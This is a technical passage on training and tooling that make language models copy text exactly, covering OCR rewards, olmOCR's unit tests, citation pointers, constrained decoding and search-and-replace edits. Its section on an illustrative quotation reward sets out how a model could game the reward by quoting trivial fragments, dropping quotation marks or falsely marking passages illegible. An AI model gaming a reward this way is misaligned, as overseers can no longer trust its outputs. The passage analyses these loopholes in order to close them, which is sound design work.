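Training a model to transcribe images also has to cover characters that nobody can read. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on damaged images of text, with every character in one of three groups:

- Clear characters, which the model must copy.
- Partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise, which the model must identify as damaged but include in the transcription.
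- Unrecognisable characters, which the model must replace with a space.

In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly hidden "e" and an unreadable "ti", so the correct transcription is "Beau  ful", even though the word is easy to guess. This is close to the National Archives' rule on how volunteers may use context.

The model was first trained to imitate worked examples, then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The reward was a weighted sum of three similarity scores, for the damaged characters, the clear characters and the final transcription. Each score equals 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. On 400 test images of identity cards, receipts and other documents, the average score was 52.2 after imitation and 58.1 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 30.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0, but neither had been trained on the format. All three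 parts of the reward were useful. When only clear characters were rewarded, the score on damaged ones was 44.2, compared with 61.3 with the full reward.

The scores for the untrained Qwen models are less reliable. The smallest and largest versions have identical figures in all 16 columns of the results table, so one row is probably a copying error.

The reward also penalizes guessing only lightly. A model that writes "Beautiful" differs from the correct transcription in two of nine characters, so it earns 0.78 for the final text. A space is also a poor way to mark an unreadable letter, because a reader can't distinguish it from a gap between words. The same training could use "[illegible]" instead and penalize guesses more heavily.

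### Unit tests for transcribed pages

Programmers use unit tests to check that small parts of a program work. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) applies this idea to transcription. Its tests check, for example, whether a phrase appears exactly, whether two passages are in the right order, whether a table cell has the correct neighbour, and whether a formula looks right when displayed. The reward is the share of tests a transcription passes, so passing four out of six gives a reward of 0.67.

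They prefer this to edit distance because many pages have several correct transcriptions. A caption can come before or after a paragraph, and edit distance may heavily penalise one of these positions while giving partial credit to a caption placed in the middle of a sentence.

To create enough tests, Claude Sonnet 4 first recreated real document pages as web pages, at about 12 cents each. A program then turned each web page into an image and generated tests from the page's code. The tests were correct even if Claude had misread the original document, because they were based on the new page. This produced 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages.

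Together, these pages, GRPO and averaging six separately trained models raised the system's score on the researchers' own benchmark from 78.5 to 82.4. The score for tables rose from 72.9 to 84.9, but the score for old scans rose only from 43.9 to 47.7. The paper reports only the combined effect of the three changes, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

A page has about 14 tests on average. If a wrong word makes one test fail, the reward drops by about 7%, whereas the character error rate would barely change. If no test covers the word, the mistake doesn't affect the reward. Designers can therefore penalize particular errors heavily by testing every name, number and "not".

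The tests don't seem to have prevented silent correction, since olmOCR-2-7B was among the models that most often restored scrambled words in FaithC4. This is possibly because the web pages written by Claude probably contain few misspellings, so the model had little practice in preserving them. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learned to imitate GPT-4.1's transcriptions of 267,962 pages, and GPT-4.1 may have corrected some of the spelling. A developer could add misspellings to the web pages before turning them into images, then test whether the model reproduces each one.

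Later systems have adopted similar rewards. *LightOnOCR* (2026) adds checks to the olmOCR tests, and *TexOCR* (2026) uses pass-or-fail tests for converting pages into LaTeX, the typesetting language of many scientific papers. Its tests cover selected sentences and the numbers in tables.

### An illustrative reward for quotation and flags

The reward below is an untested illustration that combines several of these ideas, and its weights are arbitrary. Suppose a user asks a model to quote certain passages exactly and flag any apparent errors. The test designer has planted errors in some of the passages and knows which ones are correct.

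$$R = \frac{E - 3A - \tfrac{1}{2}V}{N} + \frac{C}{K} - \tfrac{1}{4}W$$

- $N$ is the number of passages requested. The model quotes $E$ of them exactly, alters $A$ inside quotation marks, and avoids quoting $V$ by omitting or paraphrasing them.
- $K$ is the number of planted errors, and $C$ is the number that the model flags correctly.
- $W$ is the number of false flags.

The request is for clauses 4 and 11 of the lease, and the designer has changed "written" to "writen" in clause 11. Here are three possible answers:

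| Answer | Passages | Flags | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Quotes both clauses exactly and notes that the lease has "writen" | $E=2$ | $C=1$ | $2/2 + 1 = 2.00$ |
| 2. Quotes clause 4 exactly, but silently changes "writen" to "written" in clause 11 | $E=1$, $A=1$ | None | $(1-3)/2 = -1.00$ |
| 3. Paraphrases both clauses, flags "writen" correctly and "sublet" wrongly | $V=2$ | $C=1$, $W=1$ | $-1/2 + 1 - 1/4 = 0.25$ |

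If these were the only answers in a GRPO group, their advantages would be about 1.29, −1.15 and −0.14. Training would favour the first answer and discourage silent correction much more than paraphrase.

A model could still exploit every term of the reward. If the program accepts any exact fragment as a quotation, the model can earn full credit by quoting only "the premises". The designer therefore has to specify where each passage begins and ends, and check that the model attributes it to the right clause. This is harder when users ask for "the key quotation", because the model can choose whatever is easiest to copy.

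Because altered quotations are penalized, the model can raise its reward by removing the quotation marks. If answer 2 had no quotation marks around clause 11, the program would count the clause as avoided rather than altered, and the reward would rise from −1.00 to 0.25. The Delaware lawyer made much the same change to his brief. To prevent the model from doing this, the program could treat unmarked text that closely matches the source as a quotation.

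The scoring can also reward guessing. With one planted error, a correct flag earns 1 and a false one loses 0.25, so flagging a word raises the expected score whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. Raising the penalty to 1 moves this threshold to 50%, but a model that rarely sees real errors might then stop flagging altogether. Vague flags such as "this clause may contain mistakes" should earn nothing. Training also needs many passages without planted errors, for which the program would leave out the $C/K$ term.

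The penalty for avoidance has to be smaller than the penalty for alteration, or the model will quote when it is likely to be wrong. With these weights, attempting a quotation scores better on average than avoiding it if the chance of copying it exactly is above 62.5%. That threshold is too low for copying a prescription, and raising the penalty for alteration from 3 to 30 would move it to about 95%. If the program waives the avoidance penalty for passages that are illegible or missing from the source, a model could avoid the penalty by labeling a difficult passage illegible or missing. The program should waive it only for passages that the designer knows to be illegible or missing.

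Answer 2 also shows the drawback of giving a whole answer one score. It quotes clause 4 perfectly, but ordinary GRPO would make that quotation less likely because the answer misquotes clause 11. Giving each quotation its own advantage, as Authored-Sentence Credit does for sentences, would let the model learn from the correct and altered quotations separately.

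## Letting software do the copying

Training can make copying errors rarer but can't rule them out. Another approach is to have the model choose a passage and let ordinary software copy it.

### Sentence numbers and character positions

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the imaginary lease allows a cat:

1. A program stores the lease and puts a number before each sentence.
2. The model reads the numbered text and returns "21".
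3. The program looks up sentence 21 and displays it: "The tenant may keep one cat."

The model never writes the sentence, so it can't misspell a word or drop a "not". But it could return 12 instead of 21, and the program would display an exact copy of the wrong sentence. Sentence 21 could also mislead on its own if sentence 22 reads "This permission ends if a neighbour complains." Displaying the surrounding sentences in grey would help the tenant notice the condition.

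Sentence numbers are unsuitable for extracting part of a sentence, as *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) points out. Character positions are more flexible, but a small error can reverse the meaning. In "The tenant may not sublet the premises", the phrase "not sublet the premises" starts at position 15, counting from zero. If the model returns 19 instead, the program will display "sublet the premises".

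Models are bad at this kind of counting because they process tokens, not characters. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between a given start and end position. The best model got 6.75% right.

In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) tested the reverse task, in which models had to give the positions of names and other passages. Printing the position before each word raised the scores for names by 24 to 52 percentage points, but other methods still did better.

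Alternatively, the model can quote the passage and a program can search for it. If the passage occurs several times, the program also needs the number of the intended occurrence. Asking the model for this number raised scores by about 30 to 50 points on a test full of repeated phrases. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) avoids both counting and searching. Its model scores positions in the text directly, much as a copy head does, and a separate program makes the edit.

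### Citation features for developers

Anthropic offers a version of the sentence method to developers who build on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits text documents and PDFs into sentences before Claude reads them. Claude returns its citations in an internal format, and the software converts each one into the cited text and its location. In Anthropic's example, the answer "green" comes with the sentence "The grass is green." and its character positions. Developers don't pay for the cited text as output, because Claude doesn't write it.

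The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees "valid pointers" to the supplied documents. A valid pointer leads to a real passage, but the passage may not support the claim beside it. Claude still writes the rest of the answer, so it could say that a tenant may sublet and cite the lease clause that forbids it. If a product shows only a footnote number, readers won't notice the contradiction unless they open the note.

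Anthropic also doesn't guarantee a citation for every extracted value, and warns that prompting for only JSON, a common data format, may produce few or none. Developers therefore have to check that each value has a citation.

They can also divide the documents themselves. Making each clause of the lease a single block would keep the permission for a cat together with its condition, but a reader who needs only one phrase would get the whole clause.

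Other systems look for citations after writing the answer. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions without sources, then used a Google tool to find supporting passages. The citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences. Most of the irrelevant citations the researchers examined shared keywords with the sentence.

### Scans and product codes

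A program that copies from a PDF also copies any errors in the PDF's text. Software following a pointer into the report from the DAISY test would copy the report's stray hyphens. Claude's citation feature can't cite a scan that has no text layer, so something has to transcribe the page first.

Lee and colleagues tested whether transcribing pages first helps models list the Amazon product codes in each of 150 real PDFs about product compliance. The codes are strings of ten letters and digits, such as B0CNSR37BD, so context can't help a model guess a character. Seven systems transcribed the pages and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which extracted the codes. Five other models read the page images and listed the codes directly.

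| Approach | Median F1 | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribe, then extract | 93.5% | 74.5% | 99.1% |
| Read directly | 68.6% | 35.3% | 93.8% |

The comparison is uneven because the direct models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters and had to find the codes without Claude's help. The best of them, Qwen3.5-4B, beat four of the seven two-step systems. Having Claude read the images directly would have been a fairer test of whether the separate transcription step helps.

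Claude also wrote the codes out itself, so the two-step systems could still make copying errors even when the transcription was perfect. If Claude had pointed to each code in the transcript, a program could have copied it, though this wouldn't have corrected codes that the transcription system misread.

### Restricting output to the source

Software can also restrict what a model writes by blocking any token that wouldn't continue a string in the source. Semin and colleagues' method, LogitMatch, does this only for the part of an answer that contains an extract:

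1. The model writes normally until it reaches the field for the extract.
2. The software allows only tokens that occur in the source, and the model picks one to start with.
3. After that, the model can either continue with the source's next token or close the quotation.

If a model using LogitMatch has copied "The tenant may" from clause 4, it can write "not" next or stop, but it can't skip to "sublet". The method also prevents silent corrections. One source text had spaces around the hyphen in "Saint - Gaudens". Llama 3.3 70B removed them when it wrote freely, so a search for its version failed, but it kept them with LogitMatch.

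The extract is always in the source, but it may be the wrong one or end too early. LogitMatch raised one model's score for marking grammatical errors from 15.5 to 23.0, but lowered Llama's score for finding names from 81.7 to 79.8. LogitMatch also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide in full.

Strict rules work badly when an answer mixes copied and new text. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on copying contract clauses, evidence from scientific papers, code and random keys. One rule allowed only continuations found in the source. It raised the average score on code from 76.9% to 89.4% but lowered the score on contracts from 13.7% to zero, because the models had to put the clauses inside JSON and the contracts didn't contain the punctuation JSON needs.

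Their own method, CopyGen, is more flexible. When the latest output matches a stretch of the source, a small trained component decides whether to copy and proposes how many tokens to add. The model then scores each proposed token $x$. If $o[v]$ is the score of token $v$, the software accepts $x$ when

$$o[x] - \max_{v \neq x} o[v] + b > 0,$$

where $b$ is a correction from another trained component. The software stops at the first token that fails this test. While copying a random key, one model slightly preferred "Ipv" to the correct "IPv", and the correction reversed the order.

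CopyGen raised the average share of exact answers from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also produced text about 15 times as fast, because it can add many tokens at once. But it can't guarantee an exact copy, since its corrections are learned and the model still writes normally between copied stretches. *CoCoLex* (2025), a method for legal text, also makes copying more likely but doesn't require it.

On contracts, CopyGen scored only 23.6%, while fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.3% to 96.5%. Adding CopyGen to the fine-tuned model made no difference. Most of the failures therefore probably came from choosing or formatting the clauses incorrectly rather than from miscopying their words. The same may be true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 56.0%, the best of the three larger commercial models tested.

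### Search-and-replace edits

A model can also change part of a file without rewriting the rest. To raise the free-shipping threshold in the imaginary shop from 50 to 60, it gives an editing program two strings:

```text
search:  if total >= 50:
replace: if total >= 60:
```

The program finds the first string, replaces it with the second and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The model still has to copy the search string, but if it makes a mistake there, the program usually finds no match and reports a failure, so the model can try again. An error in the replacement string still goes into the file.

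Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared ways of identifying the text to change. He prepared 640 edits to Python files, then changed the files' indentation or shifted their lines before applying the edits:

| How the edit identifies its target | Correct edits | Wrong edits with no warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact search string | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search string, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
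| Approximate search string | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Nearly all the other edits failed with a warning. Althoubi altered the files deliberately, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in normal work. They do show that exact matching fails safely, whereas line numbers can damage a file if the text shifts by a single line. Approximate matching was also much riskier for edits with several parts, 39.3% of which went wrong without warning.

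Exact matching is safe only if the program makes no edit when the search string occurs more than once. When Althoubi had the program change the first match instead, 2.0% of edits silently went wrong. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) acknowledges that its tool, which edits the first match, can change the wrong passage. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine kinds of match, most of them looser than an exact one. The tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) is stricter. It requires an exact match, requires more context if the string is ambiguous, and does not edit a file that has changed since the agent read it.

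*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents name the function to change instead of copying a search string. The tool finds the function and rejects edits that would break the program's syntax. With this tool, GPT-5-nano's success rate on real software problems rose by 20.8 percentage points, mainly because it submitted far fewer empty patches. Five other models improved by 1.2 to 5.0 points. But a model that replaces a whole function still has to write out the lines that should stay the same, so it could change one by accident. Function names can also be ambiguous. In Althoubi's test, a simpler tool that searched by function name changed the wrong function in 12.7% of edits, even in unaltered files.

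### File operations and checksums

A model doesn't need to write out data that a program can copy. Haque and colleagues, who found that models failed to copy long lists of constants, recommend that the model plan the work and leave exact output to other tools. To add a supplier's price list to the shop, for example, a model could write two short commands:

```bash
cp supplier/prices.csv shop/prices.csv
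sha256sum supplier/prices.csv shop/prices.csv
```

The first command copies the file. The second computes each version's checksum, a 64-character string that depends on every byte in the file. If the checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical. The shop's program can then read the prices from the file, so the model never has to write them as constants.

A checksum can't show that the model chose the right file or that the supplier's prices were correct. It also can't verify a list if the model was supposed to remove some rows, because the result should differ from the original. A program would need to compare the remaining rows one by one. A program also has to compute the checksum, since a model that writes one itself may invent it.

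### What exact extracts cost readers

An answer made only of extracts can be long, awkward or incomplete. Worledge and colleagues compared five kinds of answer, from lists of source passages to free prose, using 480 questions. Their human raters found freer answers more fluent and useful, but harder to check. Citations fully supported fewer of the sentences, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long as in an answer built from quotations. Just paraphrasing the quotations increased the checking time by more than 40%.

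Only 3 of the 1,383 citations in the answers built from quotations were bad. All three quoted the source out of context, and one of them presented an option from a multiple-choice question as a fact. But these answers averaged 57 words, compared with 33 for condensed ones, and often left readers to draw the conclusion themselves. When asked whether two films' directors came from the same country, the system quoted both directors' biographies without stating that they came from different countries.

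Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for tasks such as legal research, where the sources are already in a usable form. For clinical notes and simplified medical records, they recommend rewritten text with citations. Their systems date from 2024, and newer models may support their answers better, but readers still have to compare reworded text with its source.

Products can reduce this drawback by pairing a short answer with an exact quotation that software has copied. The quotation still has to cover the whole claim, and Claude Opus 5's exact quotations often didn't in the test on heart disease and diabetes.

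### Tasks that still need accurate copying

Software can copy only text it already has. A model transcribing a handwritten letter or a recording has to produce the words itself before a pointer can refer to them. A chatbot without access to the source has to rely on its memory.

Even when the text is available, some tasks mix copying and rewriting so closely that they are hard to separate. A model cleaning up an interview may change something in every sentence while leaving most of the words alone. Making each change with a separate search-and-replace edit would keep the other words intact, but could require hundreds of edits. The same applies to a function that needs small changes on most of its lines.

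Accurate copying can also make a model better at other tasks. In Semin and colleagues' tests, having the model copy the whole text and put tags around the relevant passages was the most consistent way to mark them. It was also the best method for marking grammatical errors, which the model has to copy without correcting. A program can check such a copy by removing the tags and comparing the result with the original.
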